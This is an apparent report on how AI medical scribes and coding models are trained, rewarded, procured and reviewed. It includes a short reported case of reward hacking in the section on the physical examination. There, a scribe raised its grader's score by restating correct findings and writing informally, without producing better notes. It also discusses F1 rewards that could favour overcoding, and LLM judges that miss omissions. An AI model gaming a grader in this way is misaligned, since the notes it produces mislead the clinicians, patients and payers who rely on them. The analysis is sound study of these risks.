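To train a model by imitation, the vendor shows it a transcript with the note a person wrote, and adjusts the model until it is likely to write the same words. The model learns the writers' faults along with their skill. Gupta, Edakunni and colleagues (2026), in *Objectify, Don't Delete*, had clinicians check 40 notes from ACI-Bench, a public collection that researchers use as reference answers. All 40 left out at least one fact from the conversation that belonged in the note, and 32 contained a sentence that the transcript didn't support.

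Imitation can pass on billing habits in the same way. In *Can Post-Training Turn LLMs into Good Medical Coders?*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) trained models to list the diagnosis codes for a hospital stay from its summary, using the codes on file as the right answers. Imitation produced the largest improvement. But hospitals were already shifting their codes to follow Medicare's prices in the 1980s, so the codes on file partly reflect what paid well when they were recorded. If a hospital had coded too many complications, a model that imitated its records would too.

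### Learning from doctors' corrections

A vendor has both the draft and the signed note, so it could try to train its model on every correction. Jeong, Byun and colleagues (2026), in *Actionable Feedback*, studied such corrections at Abridge, the scribe company where several of them work. They examined the assessment and plan from 30,000 visits in more than 50 specialties. They estimate that clinicians added information unsupported by the model's input to over 45% of the notes they edited.

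Much of that information may be correct and important. The warning to check sodium before starting an SSRI would be an example, since the doctor typed it from her own knowledge. But if a vendor trains a model to produce that note from that transcript, the model learns to add plausible warnings without evidence, and later ones may be wrong.

Abridge's edits are private, so the researchers tested this on a substitute built from 5,821 hospital stays in a public database. Three small models drafted a summary of each stay, and GPT-5.5 edited the drafts to match what the hospital's clinicians had written. Training on the edited versions brought the models' summaries closer to the clinicians' but made them less faithful to the record. One model's accuracy score fell from 3.39 to 1.94 out of 5.

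The researchers then undid the unsupported edits before training. The models kept much of the improvement and lost little or no accuracy. For nine of ten stays, nurse practitioners judged the summaries produced after this training at least as well supported as the original model's. When training included the unsupported edits, they judged the original model's summaries better supported for eight of the ten. The sample is small, but the two results differ widely.

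Filtering is sensible, but it lets the vendor decide which of a doctor's corrections the model learns from. The filter would remove the SSRI warning because nobody said it aloud. It would probably keep the change from "a little low" to "hyponatraemia" because the conversation supports it. A scribe trained this way could therefore get better at naming conditions for the coder without getting better at warning the next clinician.

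Jeong and colleagues also tried removing edits that reflected one clinician's personal taste. Their software sorted personal preferences from general improvements, but it agreed with expert reviewers on only 13 of 25 edits. Even a perfect sorter would have trouble with billing, because an edit that most doctors make to support a higher visit level will look like a general improvement. At Irvine, clinicians added "uncontrolled" to drafts more than three times as often as they removed it.

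### Scoring the model's own drafts

Reinforcement learning can train a model without giving it a finished note to copy. The model writes several drafts of a note, a grader scores each one, and training makes the higher-scoring drafts more likely. *Optimizing Long-Form Clinical Text Generation with Claim-Based Rewards* (Jhaveri, Kim and colleagues, 2025) describes the use of this method at Oracle, which also sells electronic records. The model wrote three notes per conversation. If these scored 6, 7 and 8, training would make wording like the top note's more likely and wording like the bottom note's less likely.

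The grader was another language model, GPT-4o, which broke the conversation and the note into separate claims. It measured recall, the share of the conversation's claims that the note included, and precision, the share of the note's claims that the conversation supported. After training, recall rose from 65% to 69% and precision from 84% to 90%. GPT-4o both listed the facts a note should contain and judged whether the note contained them. Each claim counted equally, so leaving out an allergy lowered the score no more than leaving out a minor symptom.

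Jhaveri and colleagues write that a vendor could reweight the claims to suit a customer's preferences, such as brevity, style or "billing completeness". They didn't test this. It would be a small technical change, because the vendor could keep the same model and conversations and give more weight to claims that support a billing code.

*Reinforcement Learning for Out-of-Distribution Reasoning in LLMs* (2025) describes a reward based on the bill. The model had to name the payment group for a hospital stay, and a fully correct answer earned 2 points. In one version, getting only the main diagnosis right earned 1.5 points and getting only the level of complications right earned 0.5, while in another version each earned 1 point. Neither version gave more points for a more expensive group, so neither directly rewarded upcoding. But the second version gave more credit for getting complications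 right, and complications are the part of the bill that hospitals and insurers argue about most.

### How Ambience trained its coding model

Ambience Healthcare has described in some detail the reward for one of its commercial models, which chooses diagnosis codes from the recorded visit. The company announced the model in May 2025 (Ambience Healthcare, 2025) and trained it with reinforcement fine-tuning, an OpenAI service in which the customer supplies examples and a grader. Brendan Fortuner, Ambience's head of engineering, explained the method in a podcast interview, The Cognitive Revolution's *Cracking the Medical Code*.

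Each example had a transcript and a list of correct codes. The grader checked whether the model's codes matched the list character for character, and combined precision and recall into an F1 score. Fortuner prefers exact matching where possible because it is cheap and hard for a model to game. Ambience once spent $25,000 on an experiment with only 100 examples because it used an expensive language model as the grader.

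To estimate the highest achievable score, Ambience gave the task to two panels that included clinicians and professional coding auditors, who had a code search engine like the one doctors use. The panel members' agreement with one another reached an F1 of at most 80% to 85%, which Ambience took as the limit. Untrained models scored about 35% and clinicians about 45%. The trained model scored about 57%, 12 points above the clinicians. In its press release, Ambience describes this as a 27% relative improvement over 18 board-certified physicians and says that at least four expert clinicians agreed on the right answers for each test case.

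The podcast's host describes the clinicians' figure as doctors being "only 45% accurate", which sounds as though they get most visits wrong. The figure is an F1 score, which measures how closely the codes a doctor enters match the correct ones. Suppose a visit has five correct codes and a doctor enters four, of which two are correct. The doctor's F1 is 44%, although the diagnoses may all be medically sound. The more than 70,000 codes include separate ones for the left and right ear and for first and recurrent infections. Under exact matching, a doctor who picks the code for the wrong ear gets no credit for it.

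The coding auditors on the panels offered payers some protection, because auditors learn to reject codes that the record doesn't support. Neither of Ambience's accounts mentions patients, or the clinicians who would later read the notes, helping to set the answers.

The coding model also affects the note. Ambience Healthcare says its system finds the codes first, and the scribe then uses them to write the note. Reversing the usual order may help a doctor who would otherwise write "labs reviewed", but it could also carry a coding mistake into the note. If the model wrongly listed moderate depression for the woman with high blood pressure, the scribe might write an assessment to fit that diagnosis. The code and the note would then agree, so comparing them wouldn't reveal the error.

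### What F1 makes of a false diagnosis

F1 depends on three counts: true positives (TP), the correct codes the model listed; false positives (FP), the wrong codes it listed; and false negatives (FN), the correct codes it missed.

F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN)

A false code and a missed code each add one to the bottom of the fraction, but a missed code lowers the score slightly more because it also reduces the number of true positives. The table shows the result for a visit with five correct codes. Its last column uses F0.5, a standard variant that puts more weight on precision.

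| What the model does | TP | FP | FN | F1 | F0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misses one code | 4 | 0 | 1 | 0.889 | 0.952 |
| Adds one false code | 5 | 1 | 0 | 0.909 | 0.862 |
| Lists one condition at the wrong severity | 4 | 1 | 1 | 0.800 | 0.800 |

The model's score drops slightly less when it adds a false diagnosis than when it misses a real one. The gap is wider when there are fewer codes, as there are for many office visits. With two correct codes, missing one gives a score of 0.667, and adding a false one gives 0.800.

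The two mistakes hurt different people, though. A missed diagnosis mainly reduces income for the coder's hospital, while a false one costs the payer money and may stay on the patient's record for years. F1 also gives the same score whether the false code is for depression or a mild rash.

Ben Shahshahani, the Cleveland Clinic's chief AI officer, said in the same interview that the clinic doesn't want AI to add unnecessary diagnoses because overcoding carries penalties and "serious legal consequences". Yet when the host asked whether Ambience's reward treated false and missed codes differently, Fortuner said the company had simply optimised F1. Ambience could have used a measure like F0.5, where a false code lowers the score almost three times as much as a missed one.

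F1 also affects what a model should do when it is unsure. Lipton, Elkan and Naryanaswamy (2014), in *Thresholding Classifiers to Maximize F1 Score*, proved a rule for models that estimate probabilities correctly. To get the highest F1, such a model should list every item whose probability is at least half of the best F1 it can achieve. Since F1 can't exceed 1, the cut-off can't exceed 50%. For a model whose best F1 is 57%, it is about 29%:

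0.57 ÷ 2 = 0.285

By this rule, a model at Ambience's level would score best by listing even a code with only an estimated 30% chance of being on the panel's list. At the panel's own level of agreement, the cut-off would be 40% to 43%. These figures are rough guides, because Ambience's model generates text and doesn't necessarily apply a cut-off. They also refer to the chance that the panel chose the code, not the chance that the patient has the disease. But a model that maximises F1 will generally include some codes that are, by its own estimates, more likely wrong than right, leaving the doctor to remove them.

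An F1 of 57% doesn't establish that Ambience's model overcodes, because a model that lists too few codes could get the same score. Neither account gives precision and recall separately, and a hospital or insurer would need both to know whether the model tends to list too many codes or too few.

Wang and colleagues used the same kind of reward, then added training on missed codes. In each round, they found the correct codes that the model had left out and gave it some of them as hints. They skipped any record with no missing codes in that round, even if the model had added false ones. The reward still penalised false codes in the remaining records, but the researchers focused the extra training only on omissions, which is also what a hospital looking for lost revenue would want.

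### When the score rises but the note gets worse

Ambience also tried reinforcement learning on the physical examination section of the note. Exact matching wouldn't work because a doctor can describe normal breathing in many ways, so the company had a language model grade the section against written criteria. The scribe soon learned to score well without writing better notes, a problem known as reward hacking.

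At first, the model repeated correct findings in different words. Suppose a draft has four correct findings and one wrong one, for a precision of 80%. If the model states each correct finding twice, eight of its nine statements are correct and precision rises to 89%, although the note contains nothing new and still has the error. Ambience fixed this by penalising repetition.

The scores were then high, but the model had stopped writing like a clinician. It wrote things like "Grandpa's heart sounds good" where a doctor would put "Normal heart sounds". The grader had checked whether the findings were right but not how they were worded. Ambience then based 75% of the score on clinical quality and 25% on clinical style. According to Fortuner, clinicians preferred the final version.

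Ambience could fix both faults because they were easy to see, and any doctor would object to "Grandpa". A habit of choosing the more severe of two defensible diagnoses would be harder to notice, because each note would look professional and nobody at the hospital would have a financial reason to complain.

Rewarding medical terms doesn't always lead to padded notes. Olev and Alumäe (2026), in *Robust Summarization of Doctor-Patient Conversations*, describe two systems that won a competition for writing notes directly from audio. They trained both on an F1 score for medical concepts, knowing that a model might list every plausible condition to raise its score, but neither system did. The systems' notes averaged just under 300 words, about the same as those of other leading entries. A separate LLM judge found that only 0.08% of the claims in the larger system's notes were fabricated. Olev and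 Alumäe attribute these results to the precision half of F1, which lowers the score for every concept that doesn't belong.

Their result is good evidence that a concept-based reward can work, but the conditions were favourable. The 0.08% figure came from synthetic conversations, with reference notes written by another language model. Nobody stood to earn more from one diagnosis than another. If the people setting the right answers had favoured fuller coding, precision would not have penalised the extra diagnoses, because they would have counted as correct.

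### Whose complaints count

Some vendors also use customers' feedback to build tests of whether a new version is better than the old one. Drawing on more than 21,000 visits, Zhou, Giorgi and colleagues (2025), in *From Feedback to Checklists*, turned clinicians' feedback on Abridge's scribe into yes-or-no questions that a language model could answer about any note. Their checklist predicted clinicians' ratings better than the other methods they tried.

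Zhou's team kept only 20 of 97 candidate questions, partly because a language model couldn't answer some of the others reliably. Gupta and colleagues, who work for the scribe vendor Suki, argue that this approach discards many common complaints. A doctor's complaint that content is in the wrong section, for example, can cover several faults. The Suki team split such complaints into narrower questions, such as whether a sentence in the history contains part of the plan.

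To test this, they moved or inserted sentences in the ACI-Bench notes so that they knew where the faults were. The LLM judge found all 126 misplaced sentences when asked the broad question, but it also flagged 70% of the unaltered notes. With the narrower questions, it found 109 and flagged 2% to 26% of the unaltered notes, depending on the question. Much of the narrower questions' advantage came from more careful instructions. When the team gave both versions equally detailed instructions, the narrow questions still worked better for locating a particular fault, but the broad one worked better for deciding whether a note had any fault at all.

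The complaints came from a year of feedback in which clinicians rated 10,801 notes and left 3,496 comments. The team counted 480 users who gave a note fewer than four stars out of five and wrote more than two words. About 10% of these users' complaints, weighted by user, concerned misplaced content. Almost two-thirds didn't match any of the team's keywords, so the list of faults is incomplete. Complaints about billing codes needed a separate tool, because neither the transcript nor the note contains the billing rules.

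The complaints that count therefore come from clinicians who use Suki and are annoyed enough to write. The feedback excludes payers and patients who read the note, and it includes the next clinician only if he or she also uses Suki and comments on a draft. Doctors complain about a misplaced sentence because they have to move it, but they may not complain about a missing allergy, which is much harder to notice.

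Suki's own data support this. Notes with comments that named an omission left out 27% of the relevant facts, compared with 25% for other notes with comments. Even five-star notes omitted about 21% of the facts and had unsupported statements in about 6% of sentences, by the LLM judges' count. Ratings fell as faults increased, but the correlation was weak (−0.15). The judges make mistakes too, and the data come from one site. Still, a vendor that trained its scribe to earn five stars would be rewarding many notes with gaps that the reviewer either accepted or didn't notice.

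Gupta et al. and Zhou et al. use their questions to evaluate notes, and neither team reports training a scribe on them. Evaluation can still shape the product, because a vendor will tend to release the version that does best on its tests.

### Ontario's scorecard

Buyers provide a second reward through the products they choose to buy. A vendor that keeps losing contracts has to change its scribe or leave the market, so the criteria buyers use affect which scribes doctors use.

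Ontario's scoring is public because the province's auditor examined it. Supply Ontario, the provincial purchasing agency, invited vendors to bid for a place on an approved list, from which doctors and hospitals could buy a scribe. Vendors first declared that they met certain requirements, including that their software produced comprehensive notes. The agency then scored them out of 530. The table combines some of the categories in the Auditor General of Ontario's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Ontario Government* (2026).

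| Criterion | Maximum points | Average of the 20 approved vendors |
|---|---|---|
| Presence in Ontario | 159 | 136 |
| Privacy, legal and bias controls | 130 | 89 |
| Security controls and reports | 93 | 55 |
| Contract terms | 53 | 47 |
| Clinical format | 47 | 43 |
| Interface, training and price | 28 | 23 |
| Accuracy of the notes | 20 | 12 |
| **Total** | **530** | **405** |

A bidder needed 371 of 530 points for approval, with no minimum on any single criterion. It could score zero for accuracy, lose another 139 points elsewhere and still be approved. The average approved vendor would have passed comfortably with a zero for accuracy. A presence in Ontario was worth 159 points, so a bidder without one would have needed every other point available.

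Ontario gave local presence almost eight times the weight of accuracy. A government can have good reasons to favour local companies, such as jobs and easier support, but under this weighting a vendor would have gained more points by opening a Toronto office than by improving its handling of drug names.

The accuracy test used two simulated recordings. Vendors ran them through their own software and sent back the notes, which medical professionals then reviewed. All 20 approved vendors' notes contained errors of some kind:

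- Twelve vendors' notes recorded a different drug from the one the doctor had prescribed.
- Nine vendors' notes contained fabrications, including referrals for therapy, blood tests that nobody had mentioned and a statement that there were "no masses found".
- Seventeen vendors' notes missed key details about the patient's mental health in at least one of the two tests, and six did so in both.

These figures count vendors with at least one such error, so they can't be compared with error rates per note. Two recordings are also too few to rank the products. The test may have made the products look better than they are, because the evaluators didn't watch the vendors work, and vendors could have run a recording several times and submitted the best result. They only had to declare that the notes were unedited.

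The auditor recommended giving more weight to accuracy, bias, security and privacy. Supply Ontario refused, saying that the combined weight of its mandatory and scored criteria was appropriate. This defence would be stronger if the agency had tested whether vendors met the mandatory criteria instead of accepting their declarations. The agency accepted a recommendation to set minimum scores in future, "to ensure security and privacy controls are emphasized". It didn't say in its response whether accuracy would have its own minimum. It also agreed to require the results of bias tests and to consider live demonstrations.

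In Healthy Debate's *If AI scribes were the test run, Supply Ontario has lessons*, Danyaal Raza and Sheryl Spithoff, two Toronto family doctors who use scribes, argue that press coverage of the fabrications missed the bigger problem, which was that the agency relied too heavily on what vendors said about themselves. Eleven of the 20 approved vendors had supplied no independent security report. Raza and Spithoff also cite a report by the Investigative Journalism Foundation that one approved vendor had used testimonials from doctors who didn't exist. Doctors in Ontario can buy a scribe that isn't on the list, but many would reasonably assume that an approved product had passed a serious test of its notes.

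### What hospitals reward

American hospitals usually choose their own scribes, and most don't publish how they score them. But Shahshahani told The Cognitive Revolution that the Cleveland Clinic, which runs Ambience's scribe, had the first aim of reducing burnout and giving doctors more time. After a five-month pilot, some doctors threatened to leave if they lost the software. The clinic then required every doctor to complete the training and try the scribe once. Fortuner says that about 4,000 clinicians began using it within 90 days and now use it in about 75% of visits.

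These are sensible things to reward, since a scribe can only help if doctors use it. But Suki's ratings suggest that satisfied doctors can sign notes with substantial gaps. Shahshahani says the clinic discovered two other benefits along the way, better coding and its effect on revenue. A buyer that has seen such benefits may look for them when the contract comes up for renewal. A vendor could then gain customers by raising their revenue, even if money played no part in training its model.

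### When a drug company paid for the prompt

A medical records company has already put a drug manufacturer's interests ahead of patients'. In January 2020 the US Department of Justice announced that Practice Fusion, which supplied electronic records to doctors' offices, would pay $145 million to resolve criminal and civil investigations. The company admitted taking kickbacks from an opioid manufacturer for adding alerts to its software. The manufacturer wanted to sell more extended-release opioids, and the alerts prompted doctors to assess and treat patients' pain. According to the department, Practice Fusion let drug companies help decide when alerts would appear and, in some cases, draft the wording.

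The alert looked like ordinary clinical advice to a doctor. She could ignore it but had no way of knowing that a drug company had paid for it. A suggested diagnosis in a scribe's draft puts her in a similar position, because she sees the wording but not what the vendor rewarded.

The comparison has limits. Practice Fusion took secret, illegal payments from a company that wanted to sell a dangerous drug, whereas a hospital pays for its scribe openly and may lawfully want complete codes. None of the papers or interviews described here suggests that a scribe vendor has taken money from a drug company. The Practice Fusion case shows only that whoever pays for record software can influence treatment through it, even when a doctor makes every final decision.

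A similar arrangement would be harder to detect in a trained model. Practice Fusion's alerts followed written rules, which investigators could read alongside the contracts. A language model's bias toward a certain diagnosis or drug doesn't appear as a rule in the software. To find it, investigators would need the vendor's training examples, its grader and the test results for each version.

### What vendors keep private

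Vendors have published some of this information. Gupta and colleagues released their planted errors and the wording of their narrower questions, but not Suki's production notes or the prompts its judges use. Abridge's researchers published their method for filtering edits, but not the real edits. Ambience has disclosed its use of F1 and the 75/25 split for the physical examination. Neither of its accounts includes the panel's instructions, the training examples or the grader's full criteria.

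Patient privacy is a good reason to withhold notes and recordings, but not to withhold a scoring formula or the professions of the people who set the right answers. Vendors may have commercial reasons to keep those secret, since a good grader is expensive to build and easy to copy.

It is also unclear from the published accounts whether any vendor trains on payment itself. Shahshahani pointed out that hospitals keep logs of which codes insurers challenged, changed and finally approved, and suggested comparing AI with them. A vendor could also use those logs as a training reward. The model would then learn to avoid codes that insurers dispute, including correct ones such as anaemia treated with iron, and to keep false ones that nobody checks.

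## Whether a clinician's signature or a second model catches the errors

The standard defence of AI scribes is that errors in a draft matter little because a clinician reviews every note before signing it. *For the record*, a review of the software in dentistry and wider health care, gives some evidence that such checks work, reporting that human review cut clinically significant errors in speech-recognition notes from 63.6% to 7.8%. But speech recognition only transcribes, and a misheard word often makes no sense on the page, whereas a language model writes fluent sentences even when the facts in them are wrong. Sarah Matt, a physician quoted by Shryock, says that errors that look wrong are caught but those that look right are signed.

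### What the reviewer has to do

A false sentence can prompt the doctor's memory, but to find an omission she has to recall the visit unprompted and check that each important fact is in the note. Both checks depend on memory, because replaying a fifteen-minute recording would take longer than writing the note. In *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*, Taylor, Jost and colleagues (2026) asked doctors at the University of California, Davis, to rate AI drafts of their own notes. They did so a median of 3.9 hours after the visit, when a doctor might have seen ten other patients.

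Careful review also uses up the time the scribe is supposed to save. *For the record* cites a simulation in which clinicians took an average of 4.5 minutes to edit each draft, about as long as UCLA's doctors spent writing a note before they had a scribe. Clinicians may be more thorough in a simulation than in practice. *Evaluation of an AI Scribe Tool in the Emergency Department* estimates that reading 248 drafts would take 3.1 hours, or 45 seconds each. That is enough time to read a short note, but not to compare it with everything said in the room.

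### Four planted errors

The most direct test of review used replies to patients' messages, not visit notes. Biro and colleagues (2025), who also ran one of the audits with scripted visits, recruited 20 primary-care doctors around Baltimore and Washington. Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* describes how each doctor reviewed 18 AI-drafted replies and could edit them before "sending" them to fictitious patients. Four of the drafts contained a serious error:

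- a misspelled drug name
- outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccination
- a reply that missed urgent signs of a possible blood clot
- a reply that treated a child's diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes, as a stomach bug

Each of the four errors was missed by at least 13 of the 20 doctors (65%). Five doctors caught the ketoacidosis error, and only one caught and corrected all four.

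Between 35% and 45% of the doctors sent the faulty replies unedited. Since at least 65% missed each error, at least 20% must have edited the reply and still left the error in. An edited draft is therefore poor evidence that somebody checked it. Afterwards, 90% of the doctors said they trusted the AI's performance and 75% thought the drafts were safe to use.

*LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) reports that the doctors caught omissions about as often as factual errors, roughly a quarter to a third of each. That is surprising if missing facts are harder to notice, as *For the record* concludes from other simulations. But four errors are too few to settle the question, and the task was different. The doctors had the patient's message on the screen and could recognise the danger signs from medical knowledge, whereas a doctor checking a note would have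 to remember that the patient had mentioned them.

The experiment may also overstate how many errors doctors catch in practice. More than a fifth of the experiment's drafts contained a serious error, whereas the Davis doctors found one in about 5% of theirs, and people pay less attention when a tool is nearly always right. Robert Wachter, who chairs the department of medicine at UCSF, asked in Shryock's article whether he would give note 50 his full attention after 49 perfect ones, and answered, "If I'm human, the answer is no." However, unlike doctors reviewing notes in practice, those in the experiment had not met the patients, which may have made errors harder to catch.

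### How much doctors change

Doctors do edit their drafts. At Davis, 31 volunteers used a scribe for 7,545 notes in the summer of 2024. The vendor could supply editing data for 960 of these, and doctors changed a median of 9.0% of the words per note and left 14.9% of the notes untouched. One doctor changed an average of 1.9% of the words and another 69.3%, a range too wide to come only from differences in draft quality.

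Doctors may leave a note unedited because it needs no changes. They found nothing wrong with 68% of the 356 drafts they rated. But 5% had serious errors, such as a wrong metformin instruction and the omission of a CT scan the doctor had discussed. If the rated drafts were typical, about 400 of the 7,545 contained a serious error. If doctors caught only a third of those, as in the message experiment, about 270 would have stayed in the record. The true number could be much lower, but Taylor and colleagues couldn't measure it because they rated drafts, not signed notes.

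Many edits concern facts that matter to patients. Guo, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *What do clinicians edit in ambient AI-drafted clinical documentation?*, examined 713 edits to 200 notes at Irvine. Of these edits, 40.0% involved tests, procedures and other orders, 30.3% symptoms, 27.3% medicines and 25.9% diagnoses. One draft had an epilepsy patient taking "one pump" of Keppra twice a day, which the clinician corrected to 500 mg. The researchers chose only notes that clinicians had edited, so the figures show what clinicians change when they edit a note, not how often they miss an error.

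Doctors also fill gaps. In the emergency department study, they added a median of 50 words to each draft and deleted none. Some of the added words probably described things nobody had said aloud. But the doctors had to remember what to add, and the word counts don't show what they forgot.

Editing a note doesn't always improve it. *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (2025) tested an experimental system that interviews patients and drafts a note for a doctor to approve. The supervising doctors saw a clinically significant reason to edit in 40% of cases, most often in the plan. Yet independent evaluators found no statistically significant improvement in the diagnoses or treatment plans after the edits. Many edits only shortened the text, which may help a busy reader without improving the diagnosis or plan. Zhou and colleagues found that clinicians' edits at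 Irvine made the notes slightly worse on one measure, because they added more stigmatising terms than they removed.

Doctors may edit less as they get used to a scribe. Taylor and colleagues recommend tracking the share of unedited notes as an early warning that doctors are paying less attention, but they report no trend over their two months. *Consumer-to-Clinical Language Shifts in Ambient AI Draft Notes and Clinician-Finalized Documentation* (2026) sorted 207 clinicians by how they edited. Only four accepted drafts almost unchanged, while 28 rewrote them heavily. This gives reason to doubt that most doctors just click "approve", but it doesn't show whether individual doctors changed their habits.

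In *The Effect of Ambient Artificial Intelligence Documentation on Clinician Workload*, 164 clinicians in an emergency network wrote some notes with AI and some without. Their median active editing time was 19.2 minutes with AI and 18.4 minutes without, a difference that was not statistically significant.

Even a clear decline in editing would be hard to interpret. The drafts might have improved, or doctors might have learned to say more aloud for the software to record, such as which arm has the rash or a summary of the plan. Doctors might also be reviewing the drafts less carefully. To tell better drafts from less careful review, researchers would have to count the errors left in signed notes each month.

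### A second model as the reviewer

A hospital that signs thousands of notes a day can't pay someone to compare each one with its recording. An LLM judge can make the comparison for a few cents. In August 2026, Fox and colleagues at Composo, who also counted errors in three scribes' notes, tested how well such judges find omissions.

The team needed notes that they knew were missing a fact. For each consultation, a language model listed the facts in the transcript, and other models checked the list and helped repair the note until it matched. The team then copied the repaired note and removed, added or altered one fact. Removing a fact was difficult because clinical notes repeat information. Of 126 attempts to remove every trace of a fact, 55 failed the team's checks, mostly because the fact still appeared elsewhere in the note or the note no longer read naturally. The finished collection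 has 500 pairs of notes.

The team tested eight versions of a judge built on GPT-5.4. Some looked only for unsupported statements and others also looked for gaps; some answered yes or no and others gave a score out of ten; some judged once and others eight times. The main measure was how often a judge scored the flawed note below its clean twin, with a tie counting as half:

discrimination = share of pairs ranked correctly + ½ × share of ties

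Random guessing would score 0.50. The eight versions scored between 0.79 and 0.94 when something had been added or altered, but only between 0.50 and 0.63 when something was missing. The best version on omissions ranked 43% of the pairs correctly and tied on 41%, which gives about 0.63 when ties count as half.

Even that figure overstates how well the judge would do in a hospital, which has no error-free version of the same note for comparison. On single notes, the best version of the judge flagged 8.3% of those with an omission and 6.5% of those without one, a difference that could be chance. Another version flagged 42% of the notes with omissions, but also 32% of the complete ones.

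Gemini 3.1 Pro did better. Asked once for a score, it flagged 91% of notes with added or altered content but only 20% of notes with an omission, and it wrongly flagged 2% of clean notes. Newer models may do better still, but when the team let GPT-5.4 reason for longer, the gap in detection between the two kinds of error widened, even though it improved on both.

One of the judges in the study was Composo's own commercial product, whose instructions told it that omissions "are NOT errors". Deleting that instruction didn't help. Telling the judge to report significant omissions raised the share it flagged from 13% to 26%, though it also flagged 12% of complete notes.

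### Listing the facts first

A judge can compare a false statement with the transcript, but an omission leaves no text to compare, so asking "Is anything missing?" doesn't tell the judge what to look for. The remedy is to list the facts in the transcript first and then ask about each one. For the blood-pressure visit, one question would be "Does the note record the sodium of 133?", which a model can answer by searching the note.

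A judge given the list also needs to check each fact separately. When the team gave a judge the list but asked for one overall score, the judge's discrimination on a held-out set of notes rose from 0.57 to 0.63. Asking for a separate answer on each fact raised it to 0.79. Averaging those answers can hide a serious omission. With about 38 facts on a list, leaving one out lowers the share covered by less than three percentage points, even if the missing fact is an allergy.

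The study tested two methods that list the facts and then check the note for each one. In the first, one model extracts the facts without seeing the note, another grades how serious it would be to lose each fact, and a third checks whether the note contains it. The system flags the note if any critical fact is missing. The second method uses a single long prompt, which optimisation software wrote by repeatedly revising an earlier one. The software arrived at the same list-and-check procedure, but the prompt worked well only when the model had room to reason.

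| Method | Flagged, of notes with an omission | Flagged, of complete notes | What the doctor sees | Cost per note |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best judge giving one overall score | 8.3% | 6.5% | a score | $0.04 |
| Separate steps | 24.6% | 2.7% | the missing fact and its severity | $0.45 |
| Single prompt that lists facts first | 36.9% | 6.2% | a score | $0.05 |

Both methods did better on the most serious omissions, flagging 40% and 59% of them. The single prompt finds more, but it gives the doctor only a score, so when the score is low she has to reread the whole note. If the software instead tells her that the clindamycin allergy is missing, she can fix the note in seconds. But the separate steps are poor at spotting fabrications, so a hospital using them would need another judge for those.

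Neither method reliably detected when a fact was missing from its proper place but still appeared elsewhere in the note. The separate steps caught none of 57 such cases, and the single prompt caught four. These errors lose less information, but a colleague who reads only one section could still miss the fact.

Performance also changed when the team ran both methods on 261 notes from the three commercial scribes. Of these notes, 87 had a confirmed omission. The single prompt flagged 85% of the 87, but also 44% of the notes in which earlier checks had found nothing wrong. With a stricter threshold, it flagged 32% of the first group and 5% of the second.

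Suppose a hospital's clinicians sign 1,000 notes, of which 154 have an important omission, the rate in the three-scribe count. With the stricter threshold, the software would flag about 50 of those 154 and about 44 of the other 846. Roughly half the warnings would be right, and about 104 notes with omissions would not be flagged. The result could be somewhat worse in practice, because the team set the threshold on the same notes it used to measure performance. It could also be better, since some of the apparent false alarms may be real omissions that the earlier checks missed.

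No independent clinician has confirmed that the omissions in the benchmark would count as failures in practice. A good note leaves out much of what people say, so the benchmark is stricter than a doctor would be. A judge that works from the transcript also can't detect the absence of anything that nobody said, such as the warning about SSRIs.

A second model might also make doctors review notes less carefully. The software misses most omissions, but a doctor who sees no warning may assume that the note is complete. Fox and colleagues did not test doctors and software together, so it's unclear whether doctors would catch more errors with the software than without it.

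### Who answers for a signed note

The doctor, not the vendor, is liable for an error in a signed note in nearly every scenario, according to Shryock. Legal commentators apply the "captain of the ship" doctrine, which holds the physician in charge responsible for errors she could have caught. Her signature counts as a statement that she reviewed the note and vouches for it. Vendors' contracts typically limit what the company owes for documentation errors, which leaves the practice exposed.

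A doctor may also struggle to prove that she reviewed the note. Lawyers increasingly regard a one-click "note reviewed" statement as weak evidence, and UCSF has no technical way to confirm that a physician read a note before signing it. A record of how long she had the draft open would be better evidence, but it could be used against her if she had it open for only eight seconds.

Courts have had little chance to apply these ideas to scribes. *Why AI scribes are a malpractice risk, according to experts* (Brady, September 2026) reported no public malpractice cases tied to AI scribes. Bill Satterwhite, a physician and lawyer, told Brady that this "doesn't mean there are zero". Malpractice claims often take years, and many settle in private.

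Making the signer liable is reasonable if she can catch the errors. The message experiment suggests that doctors miss most errors even when they know they are reviewing AI drafts. If so, liability determines who pays for the harm but does little to prevent it. The vendor could make an error less common for every customer at once, but it has less legal reason to act than the doctor who sees the error once. The vendor still has a commercial reason, since doctors may abandon a scribe that gets them sued.

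The threat of a lawsuit is also a weak remedy for omissions. If a colleague prescribed an SSRI because the note left out the patient's low sodium, the patient would have to show that the first doctor knew about it and failed to record it. The lab result would help her, but if the vendor had deleted the audio, her memory might be the only record of the conversation. A fabrication, such as a false statement that the patient consented to recording, might even protect the doctor.

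### Whose errors get corrected

A doctor has good reason to correct a wrong dose, which could injure her patient and lead to a lawsuit. She also has reason to cut rambling text that slows her down. She has less reason to delete an invented examination or a few words of counselling that make the visit look more thorough. Review might therefore remove the errors that hurt doctors and leave more of those that hurt payers. None of the studies described here tested this hypothesis.

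In *Clinicians’ rationale for editing ambient AI–drafted clinical notes*, Guo, Hu and colleagues (2026) interviewed 30 clinicians at Irvine about why they changed their drafts. Twenty-five mentioned coding, legal or evidentiary reasons, and 17 mentioned correcting inaccuracies. The first group combines several motives, so the numbers don't show that billing matters more than accuracy. The billing edits that clinicians described were mainly additions, such as the severity of an illness, the time spent on counselling and the options discussed. One clinician said that more detail helped "to justify the level of the visit".

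Those additions may all have been true, and in one case the patient needed the edit as much as the surgeon did. A neurosurgeon made sure the note recorded how many weeks of physical therapy the patient had tried, because the insurer wouldn't approve the operation otherwise.

Other edits count against the hypothesis. Several clinicians complained that the scribe turned passing remarks into separate diagnoses or presented a possible diagnosis as confirmed, and both errors could have raised the bill. They also softened the wording to protect themselves, such as by writing "low suspicion for lupus" instead of ruling it out. *Examine Clinicians' Modification of Hedging Language in Ambient AI Documentation* (2026) found the same tendency in a large set of drafts and final notes, where clinicians' replacements added expressions of uncertainty more often than they removed them. Coders are not allowed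 to report a diagnosis from an office visit if the doctor calls it only "likely", so hedging for fear of a lawsuit can leave the practice with one fewer code to bill.

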